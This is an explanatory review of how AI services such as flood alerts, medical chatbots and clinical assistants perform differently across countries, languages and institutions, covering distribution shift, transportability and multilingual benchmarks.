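# Localisation of AI systems: how social and cultural differences change the performance and evolution of deployed services

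## What it means to localise an AI service

Localising an AI service means changing it so that it works in a particular place. This may involve changing the language it answers in, the content it draws on, the workflow around it, how it behaves towards users or how it complies with local law. Companies now offer the same chatbots, medical tools and driver-assistance systems in many countries. A system that does well in one country can do badly in another because the users, institutions, roads and laws differ. Computer scientists, doctors, economists and anthropologists have studied these differences with very different methods, and their results are easy to misread if the reader forgets which part of the service each method covers.

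In the Indian state of Bihar, Google's flood forecasting system predicts where a river will flood and how high the water will rise, and sends an alert to Android phones in the area. *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*, from the anti-poverty research network J-PAL, describes a randomised trial of these alerts across 319 panchayats, rural councils that each cover two to five villages. Phones in every panchayat could receive the alerts, but in a randomly chosen group of panchayats a local charity, Yuganter, also trained volunteers to pass them on. In a 2022 survey of 634 households, those in panchayats with volunteers reported 2.37 more alerts over the flood season than those in panchayats without, a 290 percent increase from roughly 0.8 alerts per household to 3.2.

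So "does it work?" has two answers. The forecasts came from one system and were equally good for both groups of villages. As a way of telling people that water is coming, the service did far better where somebody walked round and told them. Only about one person in five in a 2019 survey of flood-affected villages in Bihar used a smartphone. Households with volunteers were also 57 percent more likely to report receiving highly accurate alerts, although the same system had produced them. (J-PAL lists the effects on health and income as still to come, so "did better" means here that more warnings arrived, and not yet that anyone was safer or richer for it.)

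### The service and the model inside it

A model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a question or an X-ray, into an output. An AI service is the model together with its interface, the people who use and run it, and the institution around it. *Global AI Ethics* (Hagerty and Rubinov, 2019), a review of more than 800 works of social science, uses the term "technosocial system" for much the same idea.

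Technical performance is how often the model's output is right on a fixed test. Service performance is how often the whole service achieves its purpose for the people it serves. The two can differ widely. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten written medical scenarios to three chatbots from 2024, which named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. British volunteers who used the same chatbots on the same scenarios named one in fewer than 34.5 percent, which was worse than a control group with no chatbot. This was partly because users left out some of the symptoms, as they did in the opening message of 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Newer chatbots may ask better questions, but a test in which the model receives the complete scenario could not have revealed the problem.

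Good advice from an AI service does not automatically improve patients' outcomes, even when trained staff use it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI assistant in 16 Kenyan clinics. Experts reviewed a thousand of its most serious warnings and rated about 92 percent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians who had the assistant also wrote better notes. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of their patients, compared with 2.0 percent in the comparison group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate favoured the assistant, but the difference could have been due to chance. Clinicians fully followed the advice in about a fifth of the cases behind the reviewed warnings.

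Changing how a model is deployed can matter as much as changing the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two trials that used the same diagnostic cases. In the first, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In the later trial, the doctor and the model assessed each case separately, and the doctor then received an AI-written synthesis of the two assessments. Accuracy rose to between 82 and 85 percent, compared with 75 percent with conventional resources. The paper concludes that evaluators should test the deployed configuration, including its prompts, tools and workflow, instead of the model alone. Localisation needs a slightly broader test that also covers users and institutions, since they differ most from place to place.

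### How place changes the result

The easiest difference to see is in the inputs. A voice assistant trained on one accent makes mistakes with another, and a car's cameras record road signs that were missing from its training images. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. Performance also varies with language. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), every model scored higher on 1,089 medical examination questions in English than on the same questions in any other language tested. Many of the world's languages are "low-resource", meaning that little text or speech exists for training models.

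A visible difference in the input does not always matter, though. In *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026), five leading models diagnosed the same cases from six styles of patient wording. In Chinese, each model's accuracy varied by less than three percentage points across the styles, and the English results were equally stable.

People also respond differently to the same output because they differ in their habits, their norms about whom to ask for help, and how much they trust machines. Outsiders can misjudge these responses. Hagerty and Rubinov report that most families in Japan were rather unwilling to let robots look after elderly relatives and preferred care from people, although popular accounts present the country as at ease with robots.

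Localising a service also means fitting it to the social system, which includes a place's law, health care, schools, labour market and government. A laptop for every pupil does little in a school without reliable electricity or a teacher who knows how to use it, which is roughly what happened to the One Laptop per Child project, according to *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2025). The study covers eight AI services across seven countries, and the developers and domain experts interviewed said human labour was central to making the services work. The interviewees had built or run the services, and two of the researchers had helped to develop some of them. Law can also affect the model itself. *Global AI Cultures*, an opinion column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, points out that copyright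 rules limit the data available for training, so performance may come to differ between jurisdictions.

Finally, the service changes after deployment. According to IDinsight's *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes* (2025), Google launched its flood alerts on Android phones in 2018 but did not begin the volunteer scheme in Bihar with Yuganter until 2021. Evaluations from 2019 and 2022 would therefore cover different services under the same name.

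In practice these influences are mixed together. If an alert has no effect in a village, perhaps the forecast was poor for that stretch of river, or nobody trusted it, or nobody had a phone. Researchers can measure the effect of inputs without human participants, whereas studying the other influences requires people, workplaces or time. This helps to explain why so much of the evidence concerns inputs.

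### Localisation and translation

The term "localisation" was used for ordinary software before current AI existed. *Localization vs. Internationalization*, a guide from the web standards body W3C, defines it as adapting a product to the "language, cultural and other requirements" of a target market. This includes date formats, currency, keyboards, sorting order, colours, symbols and legal requirements, although the guide notes that many people treat localisation as a synonym of translation. It adds that a product may need a new logic altogether where people keep accounts or learn in a different way. Internationalisation means designing the product from the start so that others can localise it without rebuilding it.

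In one conversation in the British experiment, the chatbot advised the user to call a partial American phone number and also Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line. The conversation was in English, so nothing needed translating, but the answer was for the wrong country. Errors like this are harder to prevent in a chatbot than in conventional software. A localiser can read every menu and message in a conventional program before release, but a chatbot composes new text for each user, so nobody can check all of it in advance.

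Developers can adapt such a service in two technical ways. In-context adaptation changes what surrounds the model, such as the instructions it receives, the documents and glossaries it can consult, and the filters on its answers. For example, the service may translate a farmer's question into English, answer it, and translate the answer back. In-weight adaptation changes the model itself through further training, for instance on recordings of a local dialect. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* reports a plan to use further training to fit ChatGPT to the Emirati dialect and local law.

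OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* describes a pilot for students in Estonia that builds in the local curriculum and teaching approaches. The company says governments ask for more than a translated system. This is plausible, but the company has localised systems to sell. The work with the Bihar volunteers falls under neither technical heading, because Yuganter localised the service by training people, without needing to change the forecasting model.

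### Country, language and culture

When comparing services, culture means the shared habits, norms and values of a group, which need not be a nation. Rural women, lawyers and teenagers can each share habits that others in their country lack. A country is a legal and political unit, and a language is a means of communication that may be used in many countries or in a single valley. Culture, country and language overlap but are not the same, and AI models respond to them separately. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), all three chatbots tested changed their answers about individual and group loyalties when the prompt named a country. Claude's and Gemini's answers shifted again, in opposite directions, when the prompt was in the local language.

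Most studies record only country of residence or language, often because the available survey samples, sales figures and usage records are sorted by country. Using country as a proxy for culture is also defensible because schools, media, laws and living standards tend to follow national borders, and values might well do the same. According to *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016), the proxy works only if people within a country are similar and people in different countries differ.

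They then checked, by pooling 558 studies that had used a well-known questionnaire on work-related values. The relevant quantity is the share of all variation that lies between countries:

between-country variance ÷ (between-country variance + within-country variance)

Country explained between 16 and 21 percent of the variance in answers, depending on which value was measured. At 100 percent, everybody in a country would give the same answers. If the share is 20 percent and scores follow a bell curve, one country's average might be a standard deviation above the mean of all country averages and another's a standard deviation below it. A random person from the lower-scoring country would still outscore a random person from the higher-scoring one about one time in four. This example probably overstates the contrast, because the pooled data were averages of samples, and individuals vary more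 than averages do. In the questionnaire's original data, country explained 4.2 percent of the variance in responses.

The result covers only four values from one much-criticised questionnaire, and Taras and colleagues accept that country may be the best grouping for language or customs. It is plainly the best grouping for law. Emergency numbers, privacy statutes and the side of the road people drive on are set nationally, or nearly so, and a study of them loses little by sorting people by country. Sorting by country becomes a problem when a researcher finds a difference between two countries and calls it cultural.

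Money is the most common alternative to a cultural explanation. Hagerty and Rubinov retell the story of a doctor in California who asked an anthropologist which cultural beliefs kept a Mexican immigrant from bringing his HIV-positive son to the clinic. The father was a low-paid bus driver who could not afford to miss work. People also mistake differences in education and familiarity with technology for cultural differences. For example, someone who compared responses to phone alerts in Bihar and in a rich country, without recording who owned a phone or could read the message, might conclude that Biharis do not trust warnings.

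Tests of AI models have the same problem. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises one test set for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and another for treating Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture". In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), models standing in for respondents to a European survey gave answers that reflected general expectations about the country and missed the differences between individuals. A model could therefore score well on a country-level test of cultural knowledge and still misjudge most of the people it talks to. Country and language still have some value as measures. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) calls such stand-ins "partial windows", which seems about right, provided researchers state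 which one they used.

### What each kind of study can answer

| Kind of study | Question it can answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of transportability | When can researchers calculate an effect in one population from a measurement in another? | Whether those conditions hold in a given case |
| Tests of the model alone | Does the output change with the language, the dialect or a stated country? | Users, staff and institutions |
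| Experiments with people in several countries | Do people respond differently to the same output? | Months of ordinary use, and the local workflow |
| Usage records | How much do people in each place use a service, and for what? | Their reasons, and whether it helped them |
| Opinion surveys | What do people say they trust, want or fear? | What they do |
| Field studies | Does the whole service achieve its purpose at this site? | Other sites, and often the cause of a failure |
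| Case reports | In what ways can a service fail in a new place? | How often it fails |
| Developers' own accounts | What did the company change, and for what stated reason? | An independent check on the result |

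## Why a result from one country may not hold in another

Every measurement of an AI service comes from a particular place, and anyone who relies on it elsewhere has to assume that something stays the same. According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), a mathematical paper, researchers cannot make meaningful predictions about new data without assuming something about how those data differ from the old data. Theory can show which assumption a prediction rests on and how far off the prediction will be if the assumption is wrong.

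### Three kinds of distribution shift

A model learns from examples that each pair an input, such as a scan, with a correct answer. Engineers distinguish three basic kinds of distribution shift by what differs between the training data and the new data.

Sometimes only the inputs differ, and the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, imagine a program trained to outline prostate tumours on scans of mostly younger men. Ordinary hospitals then use it on older patients, whose prostates differ in size and appearance. These scans differ from the ones used in training, but a radiologist would outline the tumour on any given scan the same way in either setting.

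Outcomes can also become more or less common, which is known as label shift or prevalence shift. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of the 78 cases in the test data from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset from iCAD. If a program caught 90 percent of malignant masses and wrongly flagged 10 percent of benign ones, about 89 percent of its alarms would be correct with Duke's mix of cases but only 76 percent with Emory's, even though it would read images equally well at both.

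Finally, the correct answer for a given input can change, which is called concept shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting articles into local and world news. The same report on a bus strike in Nairobi is local news for a Nairobi paper and world news for one in Oslo.

Each kind of shift needs a different remedy. According to Castro and colleagues, covariate shift may need no correction if the model is flexible enough and its training data cover the kinds of input it will receive. Someone who knows how common a disease is locally can adjust for prevalence shift with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Concept shift is much harder to correct. If two hospitals grade the same scan differently, a model trained on one hospital's grades will be wrong by the other's standards, and someone may have to relabel the data by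 hand.

In practice, the three usually occur together. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* also warns that two datasets can look alike even when there is a shift between them. For example, two clinics might see patients of the same ages with the same diseases but measure blood pressure differently.

### Carrying an effect to a new population

These definitions concern whether a model's answers are right, but a government or company deciding whether to pay for a service usually wants to know what will change if it introduces the service. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers can calculate the effect of a change like this in a population where they have run no experiment. They call this transportability.

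In their opening example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of a treatment separately in each age group. They want to know the effect in New York, where the population is older and nobody has run a trial. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, only the mix of ages differs, and the researchers can reweight the Los Angeles results:

P*(y|do(x)) = sum over z of P(y|do(x), z) × P*(z)

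The symbols mean the following:

- P is a probability in the place where the experiment took place (Los Angeles), and P* is a probability in the new place (New York).
- x is the treatment, for instance access to an AI service, and y is the outcome.
- do(x) means that somebody sets the treatment to x, as an experimenter does. This differs from observing people who chose x for themselves, since people who choose a tool tend to be unlike those who don't.
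- z is a characteristic on which people differ, here their age. The vertical bar means "given", so P(y|do(x), z) is the probability of outcome y among people of age z who receive the treatment. This number comes from the experiment.
- P*(z) is the share of people in the new place who are of age z. A census or survey can supply it.
- "Sum over z" means multiplying the two numbers for each age group and adding up the results.

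The left-hand side is then the probability of the outcome in New York if everyone there received the treatment.

Suppose a trial finds that an AI writing tool saves fluent users of a language 40 percent of their writing time and other users 10 percent. In the country of the trial, 80 percent of users are fluent, so the average saving is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 percent. In another country, the same tool saves each group just as much, but only 30 percent of users are fluent, so the average is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19 percent. A ministry there that relied on the published figure of 34 percent would expect nearly twice the true saving.

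All of this assumes that fluent users save 40 percent in both countries and that other users save 10 percent. Pearl and Bareinboim use a diagram to make such assumptions visible. The researcher draws arrows from causes to effects, then adds a square pointing at every variable that might work differently in the two places. If the only square points at age, the formula above is valid. If another points at the outcome, people of the same age may respond differently, and the formula no longer applies. By leaving out a square, the researcher assumes that the variable works the same way in both places, and should be able to defend that assumption. A researcher who puts a square on every variable assumes that the two places have nothing in common, and so can learn nothing about one from the other.

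### Where reweighting fails

Researchers often cannot tell from the data which diagram is right. Pearl and Bareinboim show this with a variation on their example, in which age still determines how people respond but nobody has recorded it. The researchers have only a measure of language skill, which is related to age, and the scores in New York differ from those in Los Angeles. If the scores differ because New Yorkers are older, the Los Angeles result may need adjusting. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier, the result applies as it stands, and reweighting by language skill would make a correct figure wrong. The recorded data fit both explanations, so the researchers need to know something about how people in each city learn.

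Fluency in the writing-tool example could easily be a stand-in of this kind. Suppose that fluent users in the trial were mostly office workers who write long emails, while fluent users in the new country are mostly lawyers, whose documents must follow a fixed form that the tool handles badly. Fluent users in the new country then save 20 percent instead of 40. The average saving is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13 percent, so the reweighted prediction of 19 percent is also wrong. The error comes from applying the 40 percent measured abroad to fluent users in the new country. Only data on how those users respond can correct it, and a better count of them would not help.

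Weighting is also harder if the service changes the characteristic used for the weights. For example, people might become more fluent by using the writing tool. The right weights would then be the shares of fluent and other users after the tool was introduced, which a census taken before then cannot provide.

*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) tested reweighting on data from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same social science experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites in total. It used the result from one site to predict a range for the result at another, after adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political views. The actual result fell outside the predicted range too often, even though the laboratories were trying hard to do the same thing. The paper also cites an analysis of welfare-to-work programmes, in which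 differences in the participants' recorded characteristics explained less than 10 percent of the discrepancies between sites.

When Jin and colleagues put both kinds of difference on a common scale, the same data showed that the unexplained difference between two sites was often smaller than the difference in recorded characteristics. A researcher can therefore use the recorded difference to judge how large the unexplained one might be, and widen the predicted range accordingly. Jin and colleagues caution that this may fail if, for example, one study recruits students and the next only middle-aged people. It would also be unwise to rely on the pattern when an AI service moves to a country with different hospitals and laws. None of the experiments concerned AI services, and such a move is a much bigger change than repeating a psychology experiment in another laboratory.

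### A service as a chain of steps

Reweighting treats the service as a single thing with a single effect. For many services, a more informative model is a chain in which each step has to succeed before the next can begin. In an invented screening service, a nurse photographs the patient's eye, a model examines the photograph and refers anyone who appears to be ill, and the patient then has to go to hospital. The model's sensitivity, meaning the share of sick patients it identifies from a usable image, is 95 percent everywhere.

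| Step | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs that are good enough to use | 98% | 80% |
| Sick patients identified from a usable photograph | 95% | 95% |
| Referred patients who attend hospital | 90% | 50% |
| Sick patients who reach care, out of 100 | 84 | 38 |

The bottom row is the product of the other three, which is about 0.84 (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90) at one site and 0.38 (0.80 × 0.95 × 0.50) at the other. This assumes that nobody retakes a bad photograph and that sick patients are as likely as anyone else to have one. Service performance differs by more than a factor of two between the sites, even though technical performance is identical.

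The chain also shows which improvements would help most at Site B. A model with a sensitivity of 100 percent would raise the total from 38 to 40. Photographs as good as Site A's would raise it to 47, and attendance as high as Site A's would raise it to 68. A researcher who had only the model and a set of good photographs could not discover this. Poor images and the journey to a distant hospital both hampered a real AI screening service in Thai eye clinics.

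### The case against testing only the model

Much of the criticism of AI research amounts to saying that it studies the middle step of this chain and neglects the others. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) call one version of this mistake the "portability trap", which means reusing a technical solution from one social setting in another without understanding how it could mislead or do harm there. They attribute this partly to the culture of computer science, in which programmers learn to prize code that works anywhere. Machine learning encourages the habit, because predictions of whether somebody will reoffend, default on a loan or be a bad employee can all look like the same mathematical task.

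American courts use a program to estimate the risk that a defendant will fail to appear at a hearing. Its developers might guarantee that racial disparities in the scores stay below some percentage. But judges make the final decision, and they follow such recommendations only some of the time. If they depart from the scores more often for one group than another, the guarantee may do nothing for the people who end up in jail. Even within one country, a system that suits one court may not suit another.

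Older technologies have had the same problem. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied light bulbs and generators that engineers had developed in France and that failed in West Africa. In Selbst and colleagues' retelling, the engineers had considered different electrical standards but not how villagers might share a generator, or how people metered and paid for electricity.

Selbst and colleagues also criticise "domain adaptation", the family of methods for adjusting a model to new data, because it represents a new setting "merely as shifts in the joint distribution of features and labels". This seems right, since a judge's temperament and the bus fare to the hospital are neither inputs to the model nor answers from it, and so no description of inputs and answers can contain them. The criticism applies less to the theory of transportability, because a researcher can add the judge or the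 bus fare to a causal diagram, though the researcher must first know that they belong there. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They argue that everyone who works on a complicated system has to simplify it, including managers and caseworkers as well as programmers, and that the mistake is to leave out something that matters.

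A model can also learn the practices of the institutions that supplied its data. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, explain that hospital records describe what staff did as well as what was wrong with the patient. Doctors decide which tests to order and when, so a powerful model can learn that an X-ray from a certain machine, or a laboratory test done on a weekend, tends to go with a bad outcome. One example is a 1997 model that predicted deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia. Patients who also had asthma were more likely to survive than the rest, because they were more likely to go straight to intensive care. Lasko and colleagues use this to show how such a model can mislead doctors who are deciding which patients can safely be sent home. In a country with few intensive care beds, the same patients might well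 be among those at greatest risk.

Huyskes, Sapignoli and Primiero, in *Travelling ML Models Across Different Socio-Technical Contexts and Purposes*, distinguish between a model's travel and its translation. A model travels whenever people use it in a new context or for a new purpose. Translation means redesigning it to fit, which includes reconsidering its language, its goals and the standards for judging it. They sort cases by whether the context, the purpose or both have changed, and argue that all travel should involve some translation. That is probably too strong, since the flood forecasts in Bihar, for example, needed no changes to reach more people. The distinction between context and purpose is still useful, because a service can fail in the country where it was built if people use it for a new purpose.

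*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers. For false information, the capability layer covers how often a model makes factual errors, the human interaction layer covers whether people believe them, and the systemic layer covers the effects on public trust and knowledge. Most of the evaluations the team found up to October 2023 belonged to the capability layer, and few to the other two. The balance may not have improved much since, because *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes current testing as concerned almost everywhere with model outputs instead of outcomes.

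Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026), in *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, examined 112 papers on AI agents intended for social good, a field where one would expect place to matter. Of these, 82 named no geographic setting, and only 28 reported any real-world deployment or small-scale test. Papers on health or the environment named a setting 37 to 40 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for papers on institutions and social policy, which is surprising because courts and governments vary so much. Two language models did much of the classification using only titles and abstracts, so some of the 82 papers may well name a country in the full text. The figures show how researchers present their work and are only indirect evidence of how they do it.

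The imbalance is partly practical. Evaluating a whole service takes time and access to a workplace. It also requires "data, logs, and model access" (*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026), most of which developers control.

Results from in-depth studies of individual sites are hard to compare. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-stage procedure meant to make them comparable. Evaluators begin by asking people at the site what worries them. In a school, teachers might fear that they and their pupils will defer too readily to a chatbot. The evaluators turn that worry into something observable, such as whether teachers still check the chatbot's material, and then use the same measure in other schools. They treat differences between schools as findings, whereas a conventional benchmark would try to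 remove them as noise. The approach seems sensible, but the school example is only an illustration, and the procedure has yet to be shown to work in practice.

In a speech published in July 2026, Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, argued that AI's effects depend just as much on institutions, organisations and culture as on the technology (Xue, 2026, *Xue Lan on AI Governance*). He rejected technological determinism, which he described as the view that technology follows its own path and society has to adapt. He recalled visiting the California Public Utilities Commission, whose representatives considered self-driving lorries technically ready for long motorway routes but did not expect rapid adoption because the drivers' unions strongly opposed it. He also mentioned medical imaging, where there were reports several years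 ago of AI outperforming doctors, but the question of who takes ultimate responsibility remained difficult.

Xue's main historical example is the car, which became useful to most people only after governments had built roads and introduced driving licences and traffic laws, and after banks and insurers had begun to serve motorists. This supports his claim that institutions matter, but it complicates any simple advice to fit the technology to the place, because the place changed at least as much as the car did. His examples also mostly concern whether people adopt a technology, not how well it performs once they have. A speech of this kind can suggest institutions as a cause to investigate, but it cannot show how much of the difference between two countries is due to them.

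### What better data and stronger models could repair

However, models may have failed abroad mainly because their training data came from too few places and because the models were weak. Both can change quickly. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes covariate shift as simply a lack of data points, which engineers can fix by adding more where possible.

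Lasko and colleagues describe a model that read eye scans and recommended whether to refer the patient to a specialist. It was wrong in 5.5 percent of cases on its usual type of scanner and in 46 percent on another type. The model had two parts, one to map the layers of tissue and the other to recognise disease from the map. Its developers retrained only the mapping part on images from the new scanner, and the error rate on that scanner fell to 3 percent. This worked because they knew that the tissue layers were the relevant feature and could label them, which is not true of every problem. Lasko and colleagues also note that adding data from a new hospital usually restores performance there, but the model then does almost no better than chance at the next hospital. Broadening the training data may therefore require collecting some from nearly every place where the model will be used.

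Stronger models may even help with concept shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) covers 7,650 pairs of locations, in which a program trained on records from one location made predictions for the other. Giving the program a language model's numerical representation of each record helped it adapt. This is plausible because a language model has general knowledge that a table of incomes and ages lacks. The underlying obstacle, as described in the paper, is that data from the old location may contain little information about the new one.

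In the screening example, the reply is most convincing for the model's sensitivity. If sensitivity had fallen from 95 percent to 70 percent at Site B because the patients or cameras differed from those in the training data, more data and a better model would be the obvious remedy. A stronger model might also solve some of the problems with the photographs, by coping with blurred images or prompting the nurse at once to take another, but it could not fix a broken camera or provide a clinic with a dark enough room.

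A model can do little about whether patients attend their appointments. It could send reminders in the patient's own language, explain why the appointment matters, or even book it, and some of this would probably help. But it cannot shorten the journey to the hospital or replace a day's lost wages, and a booking is of no use if the hospital has no specialist. Greater accuracy also cannot settle who is liable for a missed diagnosis, which is for legislators and courts to decide. The trial in Kenyan clinics shows that even good advice can leave outcomes much as they were.

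Not every new site needs a full trial. To predict how the screening programme would do at a third site, a health service could reuse the 95 percent figure if the patients and cameras there were similar, after checking it on a modest sample of local images. It would then need to count how many photographs were usable and how many referred patients turned up, which a short pilot could do. Finding out whether the patients who reached hospital were any healthier as a result would take much longer.

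## Tests of models across languages and cultures

The model's accuracy is the part of a service that researchers can measure without fieldwork. For language models, they usually use a multilingual benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that they give to a model in several languages.

### How researchers build a multilingual benchmark

The cheapest way to test a model in another language is to translate an existing English test. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes this as the dominant method, and its main example is MMLU, a large English exam of general knowledge. All three researchers work for RWS, a translation company. Every language gets the same questions, so a lower score in Thai cannot be due to harder questions. But a question about American constitutional law is still about American law when translated into Thai. A model could answer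 it correctly without knowing anything about Thai law, which a Thai user is more likely to need.

Translation can also change the meaning of a test question. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software. Each agent worked on a simulated phone with the email, calendar and other apps of an invented person, and a program compared its actions with the correct ones. The team, at Meta, used machine translation to put the tasks and the phone's contents into ten languages. One task concerned events whose titles began with "Research", but the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" as job titles. Claude Opus 4.7 failed all three attempts at the task in each of those languages and succeeded on all three in both English and Indonesian.

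To find out how much of the gap came from mistakes like this, the team had an AI system compare failed runs with successful English runs of the same task and classify the causes of failure. Human annotators agreed with its classification in 128 of 140 sampled cases. For Claude Opus 4.7, about 55 percent of the gap came from the model's own failures, 35 percent from faulty translation, and 10 percent from the grading program rejecting correct results. On a single attempt, the model scored 14 points lower in other languages than in English, so perhaps 8 of those points were due to the model itself.

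The share of failures caused by translation rather than by the model depends heavily on which failures one examines, because a task broken by translation fails every time, while the model's own errors are intermittent. Among tasks that always succeeded in English and never in the other language, translation accounted for about 55 percent of failures and the model for 33 percent. Someone who checked only these tasks might wrongly dismiss most of the gap between languages as an artefact of translation.

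Questions written locally avoid these problems, but then each language has a different test. For *M-GATE*, linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, some with a kind of grammatical error that doesn't exist in English, and models had to classify each as correct or incorrect. Most models did reasonably well on the Nepali set but no better than chance on the Polish one. Burkert and colleagues do not conclude that models know Nepali better than Polish, because the Polish sentences may have been harder.

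The researchers also use a method that keeps the comparison fair without needing an expert in every language. A model translates an English sentence into another language, such as Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, and then back into English. Three AI judges compare the two English texts and score how much of the meaning survived. In a check of 300 pairs, the judges' average score correlated at 0.78 with that of three professional linguists. However, two translation errors can cancel each other out, and the judges cannot tell whether meaning was lost in the translation from English or the translation back. All the original sentences are also in English, so the test covers what English speakers might want to tell people in Bhutan and not the reverse.

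### Where the gap has nearly closed

The best models now do well on exam questions in almost every language that benchmarks cover. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety and performance report released with the model, gives an average score of 94.0 percent on a version of MMLU in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. The model averaged 93.0 percent on MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English.

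An average over 42 languages can hide a low score in one of them. If a model scored 95 percent in 41 languages and 53 percent in the last, its average would still be 94 percent. The same document says that "output quality varies by language", and a buyer would want to know which languages get worse output.

*DeepSEA* (2026) gives separate scores for South-East Asia. In low-resource languages, Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash did almost as well as in English on mathematics and science, and somewhat worse on questions about a passage. The table also shows results for the phone tasks, as the share of tasks that an agent completed in at least one of three attempts.

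| Test | Model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (*DeepSEA*) | Gemini-3.7-Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 (low-resource) |
| Science (*DeepSEA*) | Gemini-3.7-Flash | 86.5 | 86.1 (low-resource) |
| Questions about a passage (*DeepSEA*) | Gemini-3.7-Flash | 87.9 | 81.7 (low-resource) |
| Phone tasks (Caciolai and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 (average of ten) |
| Phone tasks (Caciolai and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 (average of ten) |
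| Phone tasks (Caciolai and colleagues) | Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 56.6 | 38.2 (average of ten) |

When scores are close to 100, a small gap can mean several times as many errors. In mathematics, scores of 99.2 in English and 96.4 in the low-resource languages mean 0.8 and 3.6 errors per hundred questions, more than a fourfold difference. This might matter more in a service that calculates doses for pharmacists than in one that helps pupils practise algebra.

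*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) points to small differences in reading comprehension between languages. Five models from different laboratories answered the same questions about 559 articles that existed in up to 18 languages. The researchers used Portuguese as the baseline to separate the disadvantage of a less common language from that of not being English. The additional gap relative to Portuguese averaged 0.016. This average covers very different languages, and the paper warns that tests in English may overstate the quality that speakers of low-resource languages receive.

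### Where the gap persists

Translation into low-resource languages is still poor. On the round-trip test, where 1 is a perfect score, the models that Burkert and colleagues tested averaged 0.88 for German but 0.29 for Fijian and 0.30 for Quechua. Scores closely followed the amount of text available. Across 29 languages, they correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that developers often use for training. English makes up about 41 percent of Common Crawl and Fijian about 0.0001 percent.

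Maltese scored about 0.74 despite having one of the smallest shares of web text of any language in the test, so the amount of web text doesn't fully explain the scores. Burkert and colleagues suggest that Maltese did well because it is an official language of the European Union, which brings institutional investment and carefully translated documents. If so, a government can improve how models handle its language by having more of its own documents translated, even if the amount of other web text in that language doesn't grow.

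Scores for low-resource languages are rising quickly. Among models released between May 2024 and June 2026, the average for the ten lowest-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. The average for high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85 over the same period. The gap was bound to narrow somewhat, because a score of 0.82 cannot rise much further. Letting a model reason before translating helped in all 27 comparisons, but each translation became more expensive.

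Models often lose meaning in translation when the speaker implied it without stating it. Sentences of this kind averaged 0.62, compared with 0.79 for simple control sentences. Models can also miss errors in a language they write fluently. On the grammar test, the best model's judgements had a correlation of only 0.36 with the right answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and models tended to accept incorrect sentences. The test was hard because the linguists had kept the sentences that fooled current models. On sentences chosen without that filter, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.94. A firm that uses a model to check contracts in Finnish should still have a Finnish speaker read them.

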